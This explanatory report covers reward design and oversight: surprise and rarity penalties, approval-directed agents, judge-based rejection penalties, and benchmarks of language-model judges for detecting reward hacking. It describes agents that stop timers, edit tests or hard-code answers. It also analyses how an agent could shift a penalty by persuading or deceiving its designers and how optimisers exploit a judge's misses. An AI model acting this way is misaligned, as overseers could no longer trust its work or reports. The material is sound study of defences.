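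In a harder version, the robot has no feature for lava. It receives 50 sensor readings from each cell, and each type of terrain produces its own distribution of readings. Alice fits a linear formula to samples of dirt, grass and target, and the formula gives lava an arbitrary score. Many other formulas would have produced the same behaviour in training. They give lava different scores because its readings are unlike those from the other terrain, so the risk-averse robot still avoids it.

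The method did worse when Alice first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and then defined her objective in terms of those labels. The classifier has no label for lava, so it can mistake a lava cell for the target.

Lava is rare as well as unfamiliar, so a rarity penalty would also steer the robot away from it. The two methods give different results when a feature is rare but the robot can infer its value from the designer's choice. Suppose the training map has a single bridge, and Alice chooses an objective that sends the robot across it rather than on a detour that lowers the reward by 4. The robot initially considers it equally likely that crossing is harmless and that it lowers the reward by 10. If b = 2 and the only other objective sends the robot on the detour, Alice would pick this one 99.97% of the time if crossing were harmless, but only about six times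 in a million if it lowered the reward by 10. After seeing her choice, the robot can be almost certain that crossing is harmless. A rarity penalty would still discourage it from crossing. If bridges made up one cell in 1,000 of the base distribution, the penalty would be 6.9λ.

The weight of a common feature can also remain uncertain. If every possible route crosses the same ten cells of gravel, the gravel weight multiplies the exponential and Z(w) by the same factor, which cancels. Another Lavaland test uses two sensors that always agree in training. Alice's objective relies on one, but relying on the other would have worked equally well. When the sensors disagree about some cells on the test map, the risk-averse robot heads for a target that both detect.

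Inverse reward design is much weaker against exploits that already exist in the training environment. Its likelihood assumes that the designer can foresee roughly how a robot will behave in that environment under each objective. This assumption failed for OpenAI's racing boat, which circled a lagoon on the course where it trained. The formula would treat the designers' decision to reward the boat for its score as evidence that they wanted it to circle.

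### Asking the designer

The risk-averse planner also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns the whole choice of objective into a series of questions. In its example, Alice wants an assistant to buy plane tickets. She adjusts the objective until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available. She forgets that she also dislikes overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Her final objective shows that the $7 flight is best but not how she would rank the others. The system therefore offers her two objectives, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the system learns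 that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight, which her original objective did not show.

The system selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which favours questions that the designer can answer reliably but whose answers the system cannot predict. In simulations, as few as five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. But Mindermann and colleagues concede that no question about the training environment can reveal the value of a feature absent from it, such as lava.

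The questions therefore need new environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that generates environments in which the current objective leads to high regret, meaning that the robot does much worse by V than it could have. The paper calls these environments edge cases, a usage that depends on value rather than surprise. Showing them to designers lets them foresee failures they had missed, while they can still change the objective. However, the method can only propose environments from a distribution that somebody supplies, and realistic distributions are hard to obtain.

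*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead collects the environments a robot meets in use and asks the designer about them in batches. In one simulation, each batch introduced features the robot had never seen. The method reached optimal performance after about 40 updates to the robot's beliefs, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. A program that knew the true objective gave the answers, so real designers would probably need more updates.

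Until the robot had learned enough, it was so cautious that in some environments it stayed near its starting point instead of heading for a goal, a problem called blindness to success. Liampas also warns that a strong enough penalty on uncertainty could make a robot prefer a harmful action with a certain reward to a useful action with an uncertain one.

### The surprise penalty in the coding example

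A penalty on surprise can likewise favour a harmful outcome that the designers foresaw. In the coding example, the designers gave the edited tests (E) a probability of 19%, the ordinary rewrite (A) 78% and each of the other outcomes 1%. The table shows U − λ·log(1/q) for three values of λ, using natural logarithms.

| Outcome | log(1/q) | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary rewrite | 0.25 | 2.95 | 2.50 | 1.76 |
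| B: hard-coded answers | 4.61 | 4.08 | −4.21 | −18.03 |
| C: new algorithm | 4.61 | 7.08 | −1.21 | −15.03 |
| D: stopped timer | 4.61 | 9.08 | 0.79 | −13.03 |
| E: edited tests | 1.66 | 8.67 | 5.68 | 0.70 |

Under a weak penalty, the stopped timer (D) still scores highest. When λ is between about 0.34 and 4.25, E scores highest, so the penalty leads the optimiser to the one exploit that the designers expected. Above that range, A scores highest. The rarity penalty needed a λ of only 1.61 to make A the best choice, because the earlier agent had edited tests in just 1% of its attempts. KL regularisation has the same weakness if q replaces p. At β = 2, the agent edits the tests in 75% of its attempts.

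Better-informed designers can therefore get a worse agent. Suppose the designers had never read about test editing and had given it a probability of 1%, with 96% for the ordinary rewrite, A. The optimiser would then pick A for any λ above about 1.53. At λ = 2, the agent therefore chooses an honest rewrite worth 3 if the designers haven't read about the exploit, and a cheat worth 0 if they have.

The designers could instead forecast what an honest agent would do, rather than what their agent will do. Explicable planning does something similar, since it assumes that the robot is pursuing the goal people have in mind. The new forecast would give E a low probability again, so a moderate penalty would work. But to decide what an honest agent would do, the designers have to judge which outcomes are acceptable, so the penalty would no longer measure only surprise.

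Neither forecast ever leads the optimiser to the new algorithm (C), which has the same q as the stopped timer and a lower U.

### Whether the penalty limits a system to what its designers foresee

C's exclusion suggests a general argument against penalising surprise:

1. The penalty on an outcome depends only on the probability that the designers gave it before the run.
2. Designers give a low probability to any particular outcome that they could not foresee.
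3. A solution better than any the designers could think of is an outcome that they could not foresee.
4. A penalty strong enough to stop unforeseen exploits also stops unforeseen solutions that score no higher.
5. Such a penalty therefore limits the system to solutions that its designers could foresee.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of most individual outcomes, even if the designers reserve some probability for "anything else". The fourth follows from the formula when the exploit and the solution have the same q.

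The conclusion is slightly too strong, because a high enough score can outweigh any finite penalty. At λ = 5, for example, the new algorithm would need a U of about 25 to beat the ordinary rewrite, but an equally improbable exploit with the same U would beat it too. The penalty makes it harder for a system to exceed its designers' foresight, and it removes the advantage of unexpected solutions that score only slightly higher than expected ones.

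Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a robot restricted to explicable plans may have to follow a plan far worse than the best one available under its own model. They add that a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable, since it does nothing unexpected, but can never achieve its goals.

Premise 3 is the weakest because it treats a solution's result and the means of reaching it as a single outcome. Designers may foresee the result without foreseeing the means, as with the chess program. A defender of the penalty can therefore limit it to surprising results.

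This reply works well in the coding example if the designers forecast a suitable description of the results, such as whether the function will really become faster while still giving correct answers. The ordinary rewrite and the new algorithm both do this, so each gets a probability of 79% and a penalty of 0.24λ. The three cheats keep their old penalties. The optimiser now picks the new algorithm for every λ above about 0.70, so the designers get an outcome worth 8 that none of them could have described.

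The improvement comes entirely from how the designers group the outcomes. If they forecast only that the scoring program will report a faster function, all five outcomes match the forecast, none is penalised, and the optimiser stops the timer. The designers can group the new algorithm with the ordinary rewrite, rather than with the stopped timer, only if they know that people care about real speed and not the reported figure.

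They also have to expect honest results more than dishonest ones. If they gave test editing a probability of 60% and a real improvement 38%, test editing would have a higher score and a smaller penalty, so it would beat the new algorithm at every λ. The reply shows that a penalty on surprise need not limit a system to familiar methods, but it works only if the designers can say which results matter and have reason to expect good ones.

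### Changing what people expect

An agent can reduce a surprise penalty by doing what people expect or by changing their expectations. Sreedharan and colleagues describe both as legitimate strategies and suggest that a robot might alternate between them.

In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' examples, a rescue robot crosses a damaged building while a commander watches from outside. The commander wrongly thinks one passage is clear and another is blocked. The robot can clear some rubble to follow a route the commander will understand, or it can take its own best route and explain the two mistakes. It chooses by minimising a weighted sum of the cost of the plan, the cost of the explanation and the inexplicability that remains afterwards. If the cost of explaining is low, the robot can keep its best plan and the commander gains accurate information.

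Actions can also change expectations. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested this with 60 people who watched a taxi's schedule one trip at a time. Distant passengers paid double. The participants believed at first that traffic was light, but it was heavy. A schedule designed to match their initial expectations collected four distant passengers, lost money and left its viewers believing that traffic was light. Another schedule collected one distant passenger and then three nearby ones, earned 4.2 out of a possible 5.2, and led its viewers to conclude that traffic was heavy.

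Repetition reduces surprise even if nobody learns anything useful. Sreedharan and colleagues model this by multiplying the penalty by a constant factor each time a person sees the same odd behaviour. With a factor of 0.9, the total penalty for ten repetitions is 6.5 times the penalty for one. If an exploit recurs often enough, each further repetition therefore adds little penalty.

The formula also rewards an agent for persuading people to expect an exploit. Suppose λ is 2 and the coding agent can talk to its designers before they settle their forecast. If it convinces them that there is a 50% chance it will stop the timer, the penalty for doing so falls from 9.21 to 1.39. Stopping the timer then has a penalised score of 8.61, compared with 5.68 for editing the tests. The agent doesn't have to lie, because sincerely announcing that it intends to stop the timer would have the same effect.

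The agent could also lie. Sreedharan and colleagues explain that the search that finds true explanations can also find false ones if nothing restricts it to the facts. They add that telling the truth may be computationally easier, because allowing false explanations gives the agent more possibilities to search through. This is a weak safeguard against an agent with enough computing power for the larger search.

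Designers can remove much of this incentive by fixing q before the agent can influence it. But then useful explanations can't change the forecast either. If the agent could convince its designers that it had a 50% chance of using the new algorithm, that option's penalised score would rise from −1.21 to 6.61, enough to beat editing the tests. If it could instead convince them that it had a 50% chance of stopping the timer, it would still prefer to do that, because stopping the timer would then score 8.61.

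## Penalties for what people would reject

A person or model can also act as a judge and estimate whether people would reject an outcome on reflection. Designers can make the judge's rating the whole objective, as in an approval-directed agent, or keep U and subtract a penalty for outcomes that the judge expects people to reject.

### Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent takes the action that it predicts a person would rate most highly on reflection. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* compares this design with an agent that pursues a goal of its own. One advantage is that people can judge an action with much less reflection than a whole outcome. They might have to settle every open question about what kind of society they want before they could judge a future that spans billions of years, but they need to know only what the agent knows to judge an action. If one of two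 boxes contains a diamond, for example, they only have to say which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence.

The design also avoids some problems of an agent with a fixed goal. Such an agent might take its user's brain apart to learn more about the user's preferences, or ignore a shutdown instruction because it expects to be more useful if it keeps running. An approval-directed agent would do neither if it predicts that the user would object, which is easy to predict.

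Ratings, like a veto, can fail to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under its van, and the person rating it knows whether the bridge will hold. If the rater gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, the agent crosses, because crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a short detour has one of 0.01. If the rater instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to the detour and −100 to a collapse, the expected rating of crossing falls to −0.01 and the agent takes the detour.

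In the coding example, a judge whose ratings match V gives the new algorithm (C) 8, the ordinary rewrite (A) 3 and each cheat 0, so the agent picks C. But a judge who can't follow the new algorithm might rate it 2, and the agent would then pick A.

### Subtracting the chance of rejection

A rejection penalty asks less of the judge, because U still ranks the outcomes. The optimiser maximises

U(x) − λ·r(x)

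where r(x) is the judge's estimate of the probability that people would reject x. If the judge only answers yes or no, r(x) is the share of the time that it flags x. The table shows the penalised scores for λ = 10, with a perfect judge and with one that flags the stopped timer (D) only 15% of the time.

| Outcome | U | Perfect judge | Judge that usually misses D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary rewrite | 3 | 3 | 3 |
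| B: hard-coded answers | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| C: new algorithm | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D: stopped timer | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |
| E: edited tests | 9 | −1 | −1 |

With a perfect judge, the optimiser picks the new algorithm, which it never did under the penalties on log(1/p) and log(1/q). People would accept C and reject D, so a penalty based on their verdict can separate the two.

With the weaker judge, the optimiser picks D and the designers get nothing of value. D beats C when 10 − 10·r(D) is more than 8, which means the judge flags D less than 20% of the time. A larger λ lowers this threshold but increases the penalty for false alarms. In the next table, the judge makes only the mistake named in each column.

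| λ | Catch rate needed to stop D | Catch rate needed to stop E | False-alarm rate at which C loses to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 5% |

At λ = 100, the optimiser falls back on the ordinary rewrite if the judge objects to the unfamiliar algorithm (C) 6% of the time. If the judge never notices the stopped timer (D), no λ is large enough to stop the optimiser from choosing it. If the judge sometimes objects to C and sometimes misses D, λ = 10 stops D only if the judge flags D at least 20 percentage points more often than C. Therefore, however large the penalty, a judge that flags every option half the time gives no protection against D.

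The penalty works only as well as the judge does on the outcomes that the optimiser reaches. Suppose 100 different exploits each have a U of 10, and the judge always catches 95 of them and always misses the other five. An optimiser that compares all 100 will pick one of the five. The penalised score is a new proxy, and its edge cases are outcomes that people would reject but the judge accepts. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that training a model against a judge can favour behaviour that the judge misses, even if the judge was accurate before training.

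### Whether an agent should aim at a judge's rating

Some alignment researchers conclude that designers should never build an agent whose aim is a high rating from a judge. Their argument is about the finished agent's aim, so it doesn't rule out using ratings to train an agent that ends up with a different one.

1. Any judge of complicated plans overrates some of them.
2. An agent that searches for the highest rating tends to choose an overrated plan, and the overrating tends to grow with the number of plans it compares.
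3. Plans for acting in the real world are so numerous and varied that a judge will overrate some of them enormously.
4. A powerful enough agent of this kind will therefore choose a plan that the judge badly overrates, whatever the judge was supposed to measure.

Step 2 is a known statistical effect called the optimiser's curse. Suppose every plan is worth 0 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the judge overrates the top-rated plan by 1.5 if the agent compares ten plans, 3.2 if it compares a thousand and 4.9 if it compares a million.

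The researchers give the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. A boy who cares about working hard and a boy who cares only about how his mother would rate his work may behave alike at first. But as the second boy learns more about his mother, he finds other things that raise her rating and spends his time on those. The same would happen to an agent that cared only about a judge's rating of how many flowers it had planted, so the complexity of human values isn't the cause. The researchers recommend building an agent that cares about the flowers.

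The argument does not apply to every judge. A judge that gives 1 to a single listed plan and 0 to all others has no errors to exploit, but its designers must already know which plan they want. The problem is also manageable when there are few possible actions. The designers of the coding agent in the example could check all five outcomes by hand, but a real coding agent chooses among far more programs than anyone could read.

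A more serious objection is that the recommended alternative can go wrong similarly. Designers who want an agent to care about diamonds have to instil that concern, and they might accidentally reward the agent for producing pictures of diamonds. It would then pursue pictures as hard as the other agent pursues ratings. Defenders reply that an agent that cares about diamonds wants to avoid mistakes about what counts as one, while an agent that cares about ratings gains from its judge's mistakes. This is a real difference if the agent has the right concept of a diamond, but an agent that has learned to value any clear stone has no reason to regard quartz as a mistake. The argument gives a good reason not to make ratings an agent's goal, but it doesn't establish that designers can instil the right goal more reliably than they can build a good judge.

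Other critics acknowledge the danger and try to keep the judge ahead of the agent. The judge only has to be free of errors that this agent could find, so designers could improve the judge alongside the agent, give it AI assistants, and let it reject any plan it can't assess. Optimists usually argue that checking a plan is easier than inventing one, but that may not be true when the agent is trying to fool the judge. Another proposal is to have the judge rate the agent's thinking as well as its actions. The agent would then not look for errors in the ratings, because the judge would disapprove of its looking. Sceptics object that this only moves the errors to the ratings of thoughts.

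Arbital treats two related problems as open. First, an agent that optimizes for approval might choose an action whose description alone distorts the reader's judgement. Second, if designers train the agent on real ratings, the reflection behind each rating has to be short, perhaps a week of work with AI help. Nobody knows whether that is enough to understand all the information the agent has.

The argument applies less strongly to a rejection penalty. With an unlimited approval rating, a mistake could make any worthless action look better than every good one. With a rejection penalty, r(x) can't fall below 0, so the judge's worst mistake is to remove the penalty from an exploit, which leaves the exploit with its original U. But many exploits already have a higher U than the best honest solution, so removing the penalty is enough to rank them above it.

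### How well judges detect exploits

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well language models recognise exploits in records of an agent's actions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding runs. Of these, 249 are clean and the rest contain exploits of 54 types. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs, with instructions to make the exploits subtle and realistic, and three software engineers checked them.

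The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one run at a time and 63% when it saw runs in groups. These are macro F1 scores, which combine, for hacked and clean runs separately, how many of each kind the judge found and how many of its labels were right, so they are not the share of exploits caught. On the full set, never flagging anything would score about 33% and random guessing about 50%, so GPT-5.2 did poorly on single runs. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but missed most of the exploits. In a rejection penalty, it would never make the designers lose a new algorithm, but it might well fall short of the 20% catch rate needed to stop D.

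Grouping runs probably helps because a judge can compare a suspicious run with ordinary ones. The judges identified the type of exploit more accurately as the share of clean runs in a group rose from 25% to 90%. Exploits were therefore harder to identify when they were common, which is also when the rarity definition fails.

The judges were fairly good at recognising mechanical exploits, such as changes to tests, but much worse at recognising ones that depend on what the user wanted. They often dismissed bad solutions as ordinary poor engineering. They also tended to call a run clean if the user in the record had accepted the work, even though the user might not have noticed the exploit.

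In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined reward hacking data from eleven public sources. They tested six models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of these sources, asking each model for the probability that an example was reward hacking. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge gives a random exploit a higher probability than a random clean example. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the tests finished.

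| Judge | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on long tool-use runs | Accuracy on other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The long tool-use runs come from TRACE and from MALT, METR's collection of agent records. They most resemble the work of a real coding agent. The four stronger judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these runs than on the other examples, and their catch rates were about 25 to 28 points lower. The two groups also differ in length, subject and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

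Most of these judges are small, cheap models, yet they did better on such runs than the TRACE scores suggest. Even if all of Qwen 3.5 Flash's mistakes on the long runs were on TRACE, it would still have judged 64% of TRACE correctly. The low scores Deshpande and colleagues report are therefore probably due to their instructions and scoring method as well as the judges' ability.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it sees. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that a score alone cannot reveal reward hacking, because hacking is a matter of how the agent obtained the score. In its HackBench test, a model reads the agent's numbered commands and must list the ones that carried out the hack, which makes the verdict easier for a person to check. But the commands may not be enough. *BenchShield* (2026) showed a model the task, the agent's actions and the result for 40 runs, with no record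 of how the reward came about. The model was right only 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the exploits and flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A designer who wants a judge to catch a stopped timer should show it the timing code and the log as well as the agent's commands.

All three cheats in the coding example are what Quan and colleagues call evaluation gaming. The five judges in the table were 79% to 92% accurate on this category. If they caught the stopped timer anywhere near that often, λ = 10 would be more than enough. But an average over recorded exploits is weak evidence about the exploit that an optimiser would select because the judge misses it.

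Designers can sometimes replace the judge with a fixed check for things people would object to. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incident-Arena* for 20 tasks in which an agent repairs a broken online service. Their program measures whether the service works under fresh traffic. It then restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to. An agent that clears a backlog by deleting the queue fails. Before accepting each task, they also had other agents try to cheat on it. An agent can't persuade a fixed check to pass it, but the check covers only the objections its designers anticipated.

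### Screening by rarity or surprise

Careful judgement is too slow or expensive to apply to everything an agent does. A cheaper method, as in METR's review of o3's anomalously high scores, is to use rarity or surprise to choose which outcomes to review, then have a judge decide on those.

In the coding example, suppose a perfect judge reviews only outcomes with a p of at most 0.05, and λ is 10. The judge approves the new algorithm (C) and rejects the stopped timer and the edited tests (E). It never reviews the hard-coded answers (B), because the earlier agent produced them too often to meet that cutoff. The optimiser still picks C, but only because B's score of 5 is lower than C's 8. If C were unavailable, it would pick B.

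Screening by surprise fails even when the new algorithm is available. The designers expected the agent to edit the test file, so with a cutoff of 0.05 on q, nobody reviews E, which keeps its full score of 9 and ranks first.

Designers could have the judge review any outcome that is rare or unexpected. The judge would then see everything except the ordinary rewrite, and the optimiser would pick the new algorithm. But an exploit that is common and expected would escape review. If the designers had known how often the earlier agent hard-coded its answers, they would have given B a high q, and nobody would have reviewed it.

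### Screening signals and verdicts in FrogNano

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, separate screening from judgement in this way, although their screen is a list of warning signs rather than a measure of rarity or surprise. They trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research and looked for reward hacking in 2,499 of its attempts to fix real software bugs. They used simple rules to flag attempts with suspicious commands or edits. A language model then judged the flagged attempts, with access to the official fix and the list of hidden test files.

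Some signals are only reasons to send an attempt to the judge. These include downloading anything from a code-hosting site, reading the project's history, and editing a file that the hidden tests also change. Other findings can support a verdict of hacking, such as copying the official fix from a source that should have been hidden, weakening a test, or adding a special case that only handles the reported example.

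The rule about reading the project's history shows why the two lists have to be separate. An agent may read an old change to find out when a fault appeared, which is normal debugging, or it may find a later change that contains the official fix. Both actions trigger the rule, and the judge tells them apart mainly by the date of the change. Test edits need similar care. In one case, an agent rewrote a test to expect a result instead of an error. The new test was right, even though the edit looked like cheating, because the official fix had also removed the error.

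The rules flagged 546 attempts, or 22%, and the judge confirmed hacking in 31 of them. These counts, from the paper's appendix, imply a confirmed rate of 1.2%, but elsewhere the paper gives rates of 2.5% and 3.07%. If designers had penalised every flagged attempt, about 94% of the penalties would have been for honest work.

Kim and colleagues instructed their judge that a false accusation is worse than an abstention. This caution suits a study that reports how often an agent cheats. If the judge were used to apply a penalty, the same caution would make it catch less cheating, so designers might prefer a judge that flags cases more readily and have a person decide the doubtful ones.

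A judge is also safer if its verdicts aren't used for training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a helper model is more likely to be exploited if its output provides the main system's training signal, and less likely if the main system pursues a goal largely independent of that output. Designers can still use the verdicts, for example, to decide whether to release an agent or to find and repair faults in the scoring program.

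### The reviewing load

How much work is left for people depends on how common exploits are and how often the screen and the judge raise false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts, of which 2% are exploits. The screen flags 90% of the exploits and 20% of the honest attempts. The judge catches 90% of the exploits that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, which is in line with the better judges in *RH-Detect*. A person reviews everything the judge flags. For simplicity, the calculation treats the screen's and the judge's errors as independent.

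| Arrangement | Attempts the judge reads | Attempts a person reviews | Exploits among those | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 10,000 | 670 | 180 | 20 |
| Screen first | 2,140 | 260 | 162 | 38 |

The screen cuts the judge's reading by nearly four-fifths. If a person takes 15 minutes per attempt, it also cuts their work from about 168 hours to 65. But it almost doubles the number of missed exploits. If the judge catches only 65% of exploits, as the results on long tool-use runs suggest it might, the screen and judge together miss 83 of the 200.

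Exploits may also be more common than 2%. Fu and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a study in which coding agents bypassed the checker in 10.2% of runs. At that rate, a person would review about 916 attempts, and 90% of them would be real exploits instead of 62%. The reviewer would also have more to check if the agent started finding good new solutions, because each is rare and unexpected at first. However, a person has to approve each one only once.

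The assumption that the screen flags 90% of exploits is the hardest to check. Nobody judged the 1,953 attempts that FrogNano's rules did not flag. If only 1% of those were exploits, the rules missed about 20, compared with the 31 that the judge confirmed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a more expensive method that avoids this problem. An initial scan gives the judges hints about where to look, but they read all 3,810 passing attempts, flagged or not.

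An alternative that takes less work is to review a random sample of the attempts that no screen flagged. If reviewers find no exploits in 300 of them, they can be 95% confident that the exploit rate among unflagged attempts is below about 1%. The sample is also the only part of the arrangement likely to show a judge padding and flattery, since screens for rare or surprising attempts tend to miss what is common and expected. A list of warning signs like FrogNano's could include hard-coded answers, but it is hard to write a rule that catches an answer 100 words too long.
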